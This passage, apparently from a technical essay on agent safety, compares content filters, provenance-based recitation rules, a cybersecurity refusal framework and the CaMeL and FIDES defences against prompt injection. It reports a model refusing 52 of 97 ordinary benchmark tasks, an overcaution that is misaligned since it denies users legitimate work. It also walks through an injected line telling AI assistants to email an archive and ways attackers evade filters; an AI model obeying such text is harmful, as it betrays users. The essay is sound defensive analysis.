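AWS also lets developers hand the decision back to the platform. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* describes writing the threshold as an allow-or-deny rule, which AWS's gateway then enforces.

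Microsoft's Foundry documentation is inconsistent about whether agents can use annotation without blocking. The overview limits this option to models, but an example on the page about checkpoints appears to include agents. If agents can use it, an agent that writes the GPL to a file could keep the file. When the protected-code check finds a match, its annotation can include an example repository and that repository's licence, so the user could see where the text came from.

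| System | Default check on tool results | Status | Can it flag without blocking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry agents | Probably none | Tool checkpoints in preview | Unclear for agents, yes for models |
| Bedrock Converse | None | No preview label | Yes, in detect mode |
| Bedrock InvokeGuardrailChecks | Only what the developer submits | Available in seven regions | Always |
| NeMo, standard engine | Input rails skip them | No preview label | Some rails can rewrite text |
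| NeMo IORails | None; format checks are optional | Experimental | No |

For tool calls, AgentTrust has two verdicts between allowing and blocking. "Warn" lets the action run, while "review" holds it for a person or another rule to decide. AgentTrust can also suggest a safer command. For example, if an agent tries to let every user of a computer change a file, it suggests letting only the owner change it.

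Annotation makes sense when the developer bears the risk of a wrong decision, as with an accident database. It can't replace a provider's block on weapons help, because a malicious customer's program would ignore the note. But a provider can still use annotation to test a new classifier on ordinary tasks and count its false alarms before letting it block anything.

### An accident report under both designs

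Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find out why a forklift's brakes failed in an old accident and save a one-page summary. The agent fetches the report, which describes a crushed leg and quotes 400 characters from the manufacturer's copyrighted manual.

In the single-filter design, the service scans all text for violence and for protected passages of more than 200 characters. In the other design, each channel has its own check.

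| Step | Single filter | Separate checks |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's request | Passes | Passes, because the request is harmless |
| The accident report | Blocked for violence and for the quotation | Passes, because it contains no orders for the agent |
| The call that saves the summary | Never happens | Passes, because the engineer asked for the file |
| The summary, including the quotation | Never happens | Passes, because it gives no harmful help and the quotation came from the report |

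Now suppose the report describes no injury and contains no quotation, but someone has added a line telling AI assistants to email the whole case archive to an outside address. The single filter lets the report through. With separate checks, an injection detector may catch the line. If it doesn't, the check on the tool call can still stop the email, because the engineer didn't ask for one.

In Liu's AgentDojo test, Prompt Guard 2 missed about 31% of planted instructions. If a check on tool calls missed a hypothetical one in ten of those, about 3% of all the planted instructions would get past both checks. The real share could be higher, because attackers can design instructions to evade both.

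Separate checks can also raise false alarms. An accident report may tell forklift drivers to "stop immediately and call a supervisor", which an injection detector could mistake for an instruction to the agent. The agent would then lose that one report in AWS's sample code, whereas in Foundry it would stop altogether.

Even if JDA removed the violence check from tool responses, a classifier that flags violence as a subject could still block an answer that describes the injury. The firm could raise the threshold for answers, but it would be more precise to use a classifier that distinguishes describing an injury from helping someone cause one.

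### A recitation rule that uses provenance

The quotation from the manual passes only if the recitation check knows where the text came from. Let D be the index of protected text, U the text that the user supplied, and L the length limit. The simplest rule is:

**Block the output if it contains a span of at least L characters that is in D but not in U.**

With a limit of 150 characters, the 35,000-character licence from earlier passes if the agent copies it from a file in U, because every span is in U. The rule blocks the licence if the agent writes it from memory, because no span is then in U.

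The simple rule fails if the agent reads the file in two pieces. In the copy, 149 spans of 150 characters cross the join. Each is in D, but U contains only the two separate pieces, so the rule blocks a faithful copy. A better rule counts how much protected text the model has added:

**Block the output if a passage matches D and at least L of its characters don't come from U.**

A character should count as coming from U only if it is part of a match of, say, 30 characters or more. Otherwise, common phrases scattered through a large context could match most of a song's text. The program also has to ignore differences in spacing and any line numbers a tool has added.

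With these changes, the licence passes even if the agent read it in pieces. But if a user pastes every other line of a 1,200-character song and asks for the rest, the model would add about 600 protected characters, so the rule blocks the answer.

U should include text the user pastes or uploads, and files in a folder the user has opened to the agent. It must exclude the model's own earlier answers. Otherwise, a model could recite 149 characters of a song in one answer, have them count as supplied text in the next, add another 149, and so on until it had written out the whole song.

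The rule would help with only some of the reported cases. It should allow job descriptions and leases that users supply as text. The filter would still block a licence that the model writes from memory, unless the provider also exempts works that anyone may copy. Scans and recordings are harder because the program can't search an image or audio file for the model's words. It would first need its own transcript to compare with the model's.

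None of the platforms above documents a rule like this, so its effect on false positives and missed copying is unknown.

### Quotation and translation

If a filter exempts whatever a model reads, an attacker can put harmful material in a file and ask the model to quote or translate it. The exemption should therefore cover only the model's input. The filter should still check the answer, but assess only what the answer adds to what the user already had.

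A model that quotes a text word for word gives almost nothing new to a user who supplied it. Translating a weapons manual gives the user more, because someone who couldn't read the original can now follow it. The model gives the most when it reassembles a forbidden question from fragments and answers it, as in the attack that Cunningham and colleagues describe. A program can recognise an exact quotation by comparing strings, but judging a translation requires a classifier that can compare the meanings of the two texts.

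Even an exact copy can be dangerous if the agent acts on it. If an agent copies malware from a folder to another server and runs it there, the user gets no new information, but the action may be an attack. A check on the agent's answer would miss this, so the check on its tool calls has to cover it.

### Web pages and lost labels

Web pages need different treatment from files because sending an agent to a news site doesn't give the user the right to republish its articles. The recitation rule should leave fetched pages out of U unless their licence allows copying. An agent could then quote a sentence or two from an article but not reproduce it at length. The rule would block some lawful uses, such as saving a private copy for a subscriber. The user's own folder may also contain pirated books, which it would let through.

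The "trusted" search results in AWS's example could also cause problems. A developer may trust a documentation site to be accurate, but that doesn't give anyone the right to copy its pages, and a comment section could contain instructions from a stranger. Leaving the site untagged would save time and money, but the developer could miss an attack.

Labels are also easy to lose. In a long task, an agent's program may replace old messages with a summary. The model wrote the summary, but the facts in it may come from a user, a file and a hostile web page. If the program labels the summary as model text, the label hides the fact that some of it came from the web page. If the program gives the whole summary the label of its least trusted source, everything the agent later derives from it is treated as untrusted too. CaMeL and FIDES, two research designs, avoid some of this by tracking labels outside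 the model.

The recitation rule is less affected because a summary rarely contains long exact matches. The service could also keep a small Bloom filter of the user-supplied text after the program trims the history.

Labels can also be false, because the developer's program supplies them when it resends the conversation with each request. NVIDIA accordingly notes that its check of tool results is not "server-verified provenance". For recitation, a false "user" label does little damage, because anyone who sends a protected text under that label already has the text. A false label matters more for harm classification, because an attacker can disguise a forbidden request as a tool result if the service treats tool results leniently. The provider can rely on the label only for tools that it runs itself, such as its own web search.

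### When the input and output matter together

In cybersecurity, a harmless-looking output may complete an attack that began in the input, so exchange classifiers read both. A separate check on the output can also read the whole context, as long as it judges what the output contributes and doesn't block the agent merely because a file contains malware.

Comparing the classifier's scores before and after the answer is not enough to tell whether the answer is dangerous. A context full of exploit code might already score 0.97, and a working attack might raise the score to 0.99. In another task, a harmless function might raise the score by the same amount, from 0.01 to 0.03. A classifier therefore needs training examples in which people have labelled how much each answer contributes to an attack.

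*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) provides one set of categories for this. In its examples, an agent always receives the same private Python codebase, and only the request changes.

| Request | Contribution to an attack |
|---|---|
| Find syntax errors and unused imports | None or almost none |
| Find common security vulnerabilities | Minimal |
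| Find vulnerabilities and write exploits for them | Meaningful |
| Write the exploits, find targets online and attack them | Full or nearly full |

The categories separate the four requests by the work the model would do, whereas a filter that reacted mainly to the codebase would treat them all alike.

### Deciding by technical content

Linder and colleagues, most of them at the company Irregular, published the framework in February 2026. They argue that stated intentions are a poor basis for refusing a request. Three leading models refused a request to search cloud storage for passwords, download the files and delete the logs, but complied when only the opening of the request changed.

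The researchers asked security experts to write benign, ambiguous and malicious requests, then label them while ignoring the stated purpose. They looked for pairs that seemed alike but deserved different decisions, and refined the framework until it could separate them. The result has five dimensions:

- **Offensive Action Contribution:** how much of an attack the model would carry out.
- **Offensive Risk:** how likely and how severe the harm would be.
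- **Technical Complexity:** how much expertise the response would show.
- **Defensive Benefit:** how much the response could improve security.
- **Expected Frequency for Legitimate Users:** how often people make such requests for good reasons.

The risk of a single response depends on how much it raises an attacker's chance of success and how much harm the attack would do. If p₀ is the chance of success without the model, p₁ the chance with it and H the harm, we can write this as:

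**Offensive value = (p₁ − p₀) × H**

The contribution and complexity ratings help estimate p₁ − p₀. A response that completes most of a task may still add little if a beginner could do the same with a web search.

In another example, users ask how to make software start automatically on a Windows computer or a Cisco Meraki network device. Three classifications of attacks put both requests in the same category, because attackers use this method to stay in a system. Linder and colleagues rate the Windows request as low-risk, simple and quite common, and the Cisco request as medium-risk, expert-level and quite uncommon. A company could therefore allow the first and refuse the second.

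Under the framework, each company sets its own final policy. The most restrictive example policy allows only requests with low Offensive Risk and at least moderate Defensive Benefit. Taken literally, this policy would block requests to convert JPG images to PNG, which the paper lists as having negligible defensive benefit. The policy makes sense only for requests already identified as concerning cybersecurity.

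Experts assigned the ratings by hand, and the researchers leave automatic labelling to future work. The experts disagreed about some cases, including how much skill it takes to extract data from a Windows password database.

A more serious limitation for agents is that the framework rates each prompt without the conversation around it. An attacker can split an attack into small requests that each contribute little. AgentTrust tries to catch this by tracking the order of an agent's actions, such as reading a file of secrets, encoding it and sending it to a website. The framework also has no separate rule for tool results. The paper doesn't apply it to an agent that only reads an exploit, but doing so is a natural extension because reading alone contributes nothing to an attack.

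Linder and colleagues also suggest that a later version distinguish between giving advice and taking action. A company could then let a model explain an exploit but not run it.

### Deciding by verified identity

A filter can't always decide from content alone what to block, because a hired security tester and a criminal may need the same exploit. Linder and colleagues suggest giving verified users more access, which Anthropic already does through its Cyber Verification Program. In October 2026, Anthropic replaced the program's single level of access with three tiers: Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access.

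Individuals can apply only for Defense Access. Organisations submit one application describing their work, and Anthropic assigns the highest tier they qualify for. For Specialized Access, it reviews each organisation in depth with the US government. Unverified users can still review code, look for vulnerabilities in their own source code and sort security alerts.

Verification could also prevent blocks caused by text that an agent reads. In the earlier example, an article about malware pushed the estimated chance of harm over a threshold of 0.1%. If verification lowered the starting estimate from 0.05% to 0.005%, the same article would raise it only to about 0.02%, and the request would pass. These numbers are invented, and Anthropic describes the change only as "reduced blocking classifiers".

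Anthropic replaces some of the blocking with monitoring. This is similar to annotation, except that the flag goes to Anthropic instead of the customer's software. The program normally requires customers to let Anthropic retain their data, and people must be able to review automated safety flags. Amazon Bedrock doesn't yet support that review, so only certain customers can use the program there.

Approval covers security work on an organisation's own code and systems. A company that tests its clients' systems has to apply separately for each service, and its clients may receive finished reports but not use the model themselves. Developers who use Claude through another company's coding tool can get verified access only if that tool supports the program. Approved users can still have requests blocked if their work falls outside their tier.

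Verification also makes the check on tool results more important. If a malware sample contains a hidden command and the agent obeys it, the attacker can use an account with weaker blocks. Anthropic's security rules require Defense customers to adopt phishing-resistant logins and stop using API keys by 15 December 2026. These rules protect against stolen accounts but not against this attack.

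## Moving text without having the model rewrite it

Even a check that accounts for where text came from has to evaluate a copied file as the model writes it out. Developers can often avoid this by having software move the text, so that the model generates only a short instruction.

### Copying and downloading

An agent with a command line can copy the 35,000-character licence to a new folder with the 26-character command "cp old/LICENSE new/LICENSE". The operating system copies the file, so the licence text doesn't enter the model's context or output. A recitation check then has nothing to match, and a harm classifier scores only the command.

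Anthropic's *code execution tool* lets Claude run commands and create, view and edit files in a sandbox. According to Anthropic, if a command saves a file in a special output folder, the tool returns the file's ID, which the developer's program can use to download the file directly. But the agent has to avoid printing the file. If it uses "cat", a command that displays a file's contents, the text comes back as a tool result and stays in the context.

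A download can work the same way if the tool saves the page to disk instead of returning its text. This would not have helped at first in mccoyb's GPL case, because the website was refusing requests. But the agent could have retried the download later instead of writing the licence itself.

### Edits and rewrites

An edit tool changes part of a file and leaves the rest alone. Suppose a developer wants to change one 70-character line in a 35,000-character file. The estimates for the two edits below include 100 characters for the file's path and the names of the tool's fields.

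| Method | Characters generated | Longest passage copied from the file |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the whole file | About 35,000 | More than 17,000 |
| Quote the old line and give the new one | About 240 | 70 |
| Give the line number and the new line | About 170 | None |

Quoting the old line takes less than 1% of the characters needed for rewriting the whole file, and it stays under a 150-character recitation limit. But if the same line occurs twice in the file, the agent may have to quote the lines around it to identify the right one, and three lines come to 210 characters, which is over the limit.

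Edits help less with harm classifiers, because the agent usually has to read the part of the file it is changing, and an exchange classifier can still react to that text. A script can avoid this when the change is mechanical. For example, a few lines of code can convert a folder of files from one character encoding to another without the model reading any of them.

### Passing results by name

Most agent frameworks copy data as text at every step, according to *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026). A framework can instead store a tool's result and give the model a name for it. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), for instance, a tool call can refer to an earlier call's result by number rather than repeating it.

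Agents that write code can move text in ordinary variables. Willison (2025) reproduces an example from Anthropic in which code fetches a transcript from Google Drive, holds it in a variable and passes it to Salesforce, a customer database. In another of Anthropic's examples, quoted in mbgsec's *Code execution with MCP* (2025), customers' names and phone numbers move from a spreadsheet to Salesforce "but never through the model".

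In *Solving Context Window Overflow in AI Agents*, IBM researchers Labate, Azevedo and colleagues (2025) built a version for results too large for a model's context. A wrapper around each tool stores large results and returns a short path. When the model gives this path to another tool, the wrapper replaces it with the stored data. In 50 runs of a test on a chemical safety data sheet, average token use fell from 6,411 to 842 and average time from 43 seconds to 11.

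In their log of another task, a search for similar molecules, the model passed a grid of about two million numbers from one tool to the next by name. But it then retrieved the list of matching molecules and wrote it out for the user, so an output filter would still have checked that list.

Passing data by name can also prevent copying errors. In a case study with six queries about a graph, *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) found that giving the model a reference to the data was generally more accurate than copying the data into the prompt.

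### How CaMeL works

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published CaMeL in 2025 as a defence against prompt injection. It builds on a 2023 proposal by Willison to have one model plan the task and another read untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate it with an agent that has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him a message:

1. The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no tool results. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
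2. CaMeL's interpreter, the software that runs the program, reads the channel and stores the text in a variable called "messages". It adds labels that record where the text came from and who may read it.
3. The program asks a restricted model to extract Bob's address from "messages". This model has no tools, and its answer must have the form of an email address. The interpreter stores the answer as "email" and marks it as untrusted, because it came from untrusted text.
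4. Before the interpreter sends the message, a rule checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

The planning model has used the address without reading it. A hidden instruction in the channel can't add a step to the program, but it could make the restricted model return an attacker's address. The labels are there to catch this. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a similar example, in which the agent can write to a trusted address but needs the user's approval to write to an unknown one.

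### How FIDES works

FIDES, from Microsoft, keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses its next tool call after each result. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the example of a user who wants a summary of three emails sent to someone on Slack:

1. The planning model calls the email tool. FIDES stores the untrusted text and gives the model the name "#read_emails_0".
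2. The planning model asks a restricted model to summarise "#read_emails_0". FIDES stores the summary as "#query_llm_0".
3. The planning model calls the Slack tool with "#query_llm_0" as the message. FIDES checks the labels, then inserts the summary.

If the user only wants to forward the emails, the planning model can skip the second step and pass "#read_emails_0" directly to Slack.

FIDES gives new text the combined labels of its sources. If z comes from x and y, then:

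**z is trusted only if both x and y are trusted.**

**readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)**

If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one email, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

Sometimes the planning model needs to know what a text contains before choosing the next step. It can ask the restricted model a yes-or-no question and read only the answer, or it can open the whole text. Opening untrusted text makes the planning model's context untrusted, and FIDES then blocks actions such as bank transfers. According to Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, CaMeL doesn't have this option. Its program can choose between steps written in advance, but it can't add new ones after reading a result.

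### Task success and cost

The table shows the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that agents completed when nobody was attacking them. The FIDES figures are simple averages over the benchmark's four sets of tasks. The CaMeL figures come from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), which adapted the benchmark so that a main agent delegates work to other agents, each running CaMeL.

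| Design and model | Unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| CaMeL, GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | 84% | 50% |

In the same adapted benchmark, CaMeL cut the average success rate of attacks on five models from 12.9% to 0.2%, and Costa and colleagues found no real successes against FIDES with its rules switched on. But an agent protected this way may complete far fewer ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a test of CaMeL's published code on the original benchmark in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks.

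Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most failures to planning before seeing the data, which stronger models seem to handle better. For FIDES, part of the loss comes from the security rules. A basic agent with similar rules but no stored variables completed only 42% of tasks, so passing text by name recovered some of the loss the rules caused.

FIDES looks better when the comparison includes the work of supervising agents. In tests by Kolluri and colleagues with the model o3-mini, FIDES completed 50.1% of tasks without any human approval, compared with 24.3% for a basic agent that had to ask before every consequential action.

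The number of extra tokens needed varies widely. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that for the median AgentDojo task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which covers 17 tasks on a simulated desktop, input rose from 1.80 million to 2.95 million tokens and output from 13,120 to 456,105. Some of the increase may come from repeated attempts, because the protected agent could try each task up to five times.

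*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) found the opposite with a CaMeL-style agent, which used about a fifth as many tokens per successful task as an ordinary agent. The CaMeL-style agent wrote a single plan at the start, whereas an ordinary agent's model processes a growing history at every step. Costa and colleagues have not optimised FIDES for efficiency, and each question to its restricted model adds a turn.

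### Possible effects on filter errors

Neither CaMeL nor FIDES was built to reduce content-filter errors, and none of these tests measures whether they do, but it is reasonable to infer that they could. If the agent rewriting a login page had stored the security report as "#read_file_0", request 40 would have contained that name instead of a working exploit. An agent that copied the licence by name would have generated a few characters instead of 35,000.

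However, FIDES hides text based on whether it is trusted, not on its length or subject. If FIDES treated the developer's own project folder as trusted, it would show the planning model the whole security report. To reduce filter errors, a developer would need a different rule, such as storing every long result, as the IBM wrappers do.

In the desktop test, the protected agent also generated about 35 times as much text, which gives an output filter more to check and could lead to more mistaken blocks. Most of that text may be harmless program code, but filters have blocked such code from coding agents too.

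The closest evidence is that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks in the test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, who suspect that the model associates the benchmark with attacks. The count probably combines the protected and unprotected runs, because the unprotected agent completed 67 tasks and so can't have refused 52.

If so, we can get the agents' results on those 52 tasks by subtracting their results on the other 45 from their totals. The unprotected agent completed 26, and the agent with CaMeL completed 14. This gives no sign that CaMeL reduced refusals, although the agent with CaMeL could have failed some of these tasks for other reasons.

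### Tasks that require reading

Summarising a report, translating a letter and reviewing code all require a model to read the text. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by what the agent needs to read, and their percentages correspond to these numbers:

| What the task needs | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Passing results by name | 26 |
| A restricted model to read some text, with the steps fixed in advance | 51 |
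| A choice of steps that depends on what the text contains | 20 |

A model therefore has to read the text in 71 of the 97 tasks. The last group is the hardest to protect. For example, one task asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it precisely. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) tested CaMeL on this task without security rules, the planning model wrote a program that could run whichever tool the file named, and two attacks succeeded.

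Requests to a restricted model can be blocked like any others. If the login agent sends it the security report to summarise, the provider's classifier reads the exploit in that request. The request may also leave out helpful context, such as the fact that the user is only repairing a login page.

But separating the models should limit the damage from a block. Only the restricted model's request contains the exploit, so the planning model could receive an error and continue with the rest of the task. It could also send the report to a different restricted model. The CaMeL paper, quoted by Willison, suggests that a smaller model on the user's own computer could do the reading. The planning model's provider would then never receive the text, so its filters couldn't block it or catch misuse. The developer might therefore want to run a guard model locally.

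Separation can fail when agents delegate work. In one experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, the main agent inserted a stored summary of job applicants into its instruction to a second agent. The second agent's planning model read the summary as part of the instruction and retyped it in its own program. This exposed the model to hidden commands and brought back the copying that variables are meant to avoid. To prevent this, the researchers send instructions and stored values through separate fields. With GPT-5.5, this lowered task success further, from 73.2% to 66.0%.

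### Rules for the destination

Moving text directly also removes an output check that someone may have wanted. An agent can use one copy command to put a pirated book on a public website, and a filter that checks only the command may find nothing wrong with it. The software that controls the destination therefore needs its own rule:

| Destination | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Another private folder | Allow the copy |
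| A public website | Check for protected text and permission to publish it |
| A server that will run the file | Scan for malware and require authorisation |
| An email or chat message | Check that every recipient may read the text |

FIDES already has a rule like the last one. For a public website, FIDES's labels would also need to record who may republish the text.

The rule should apply to the finished file as well as to each change. A model could write a 1,200-character song into a file in ten edits of 120 characters, each under a 150-character recitation limit. A check of the finished file before publication would find the whole song.

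Developers could check some of these rules before the agent acts. Nikolaou and colleagues extended CaMeL with software that examines every path through a program before the first tool runs. One of its rules forbids the agent to disconnect a computer from the network until the agent has confirmed that it is the right computer. A similar rule could forbid publishing a file before a licence check. The software may reject some safe programs because it simplifies loops and considers paths that could never occur.
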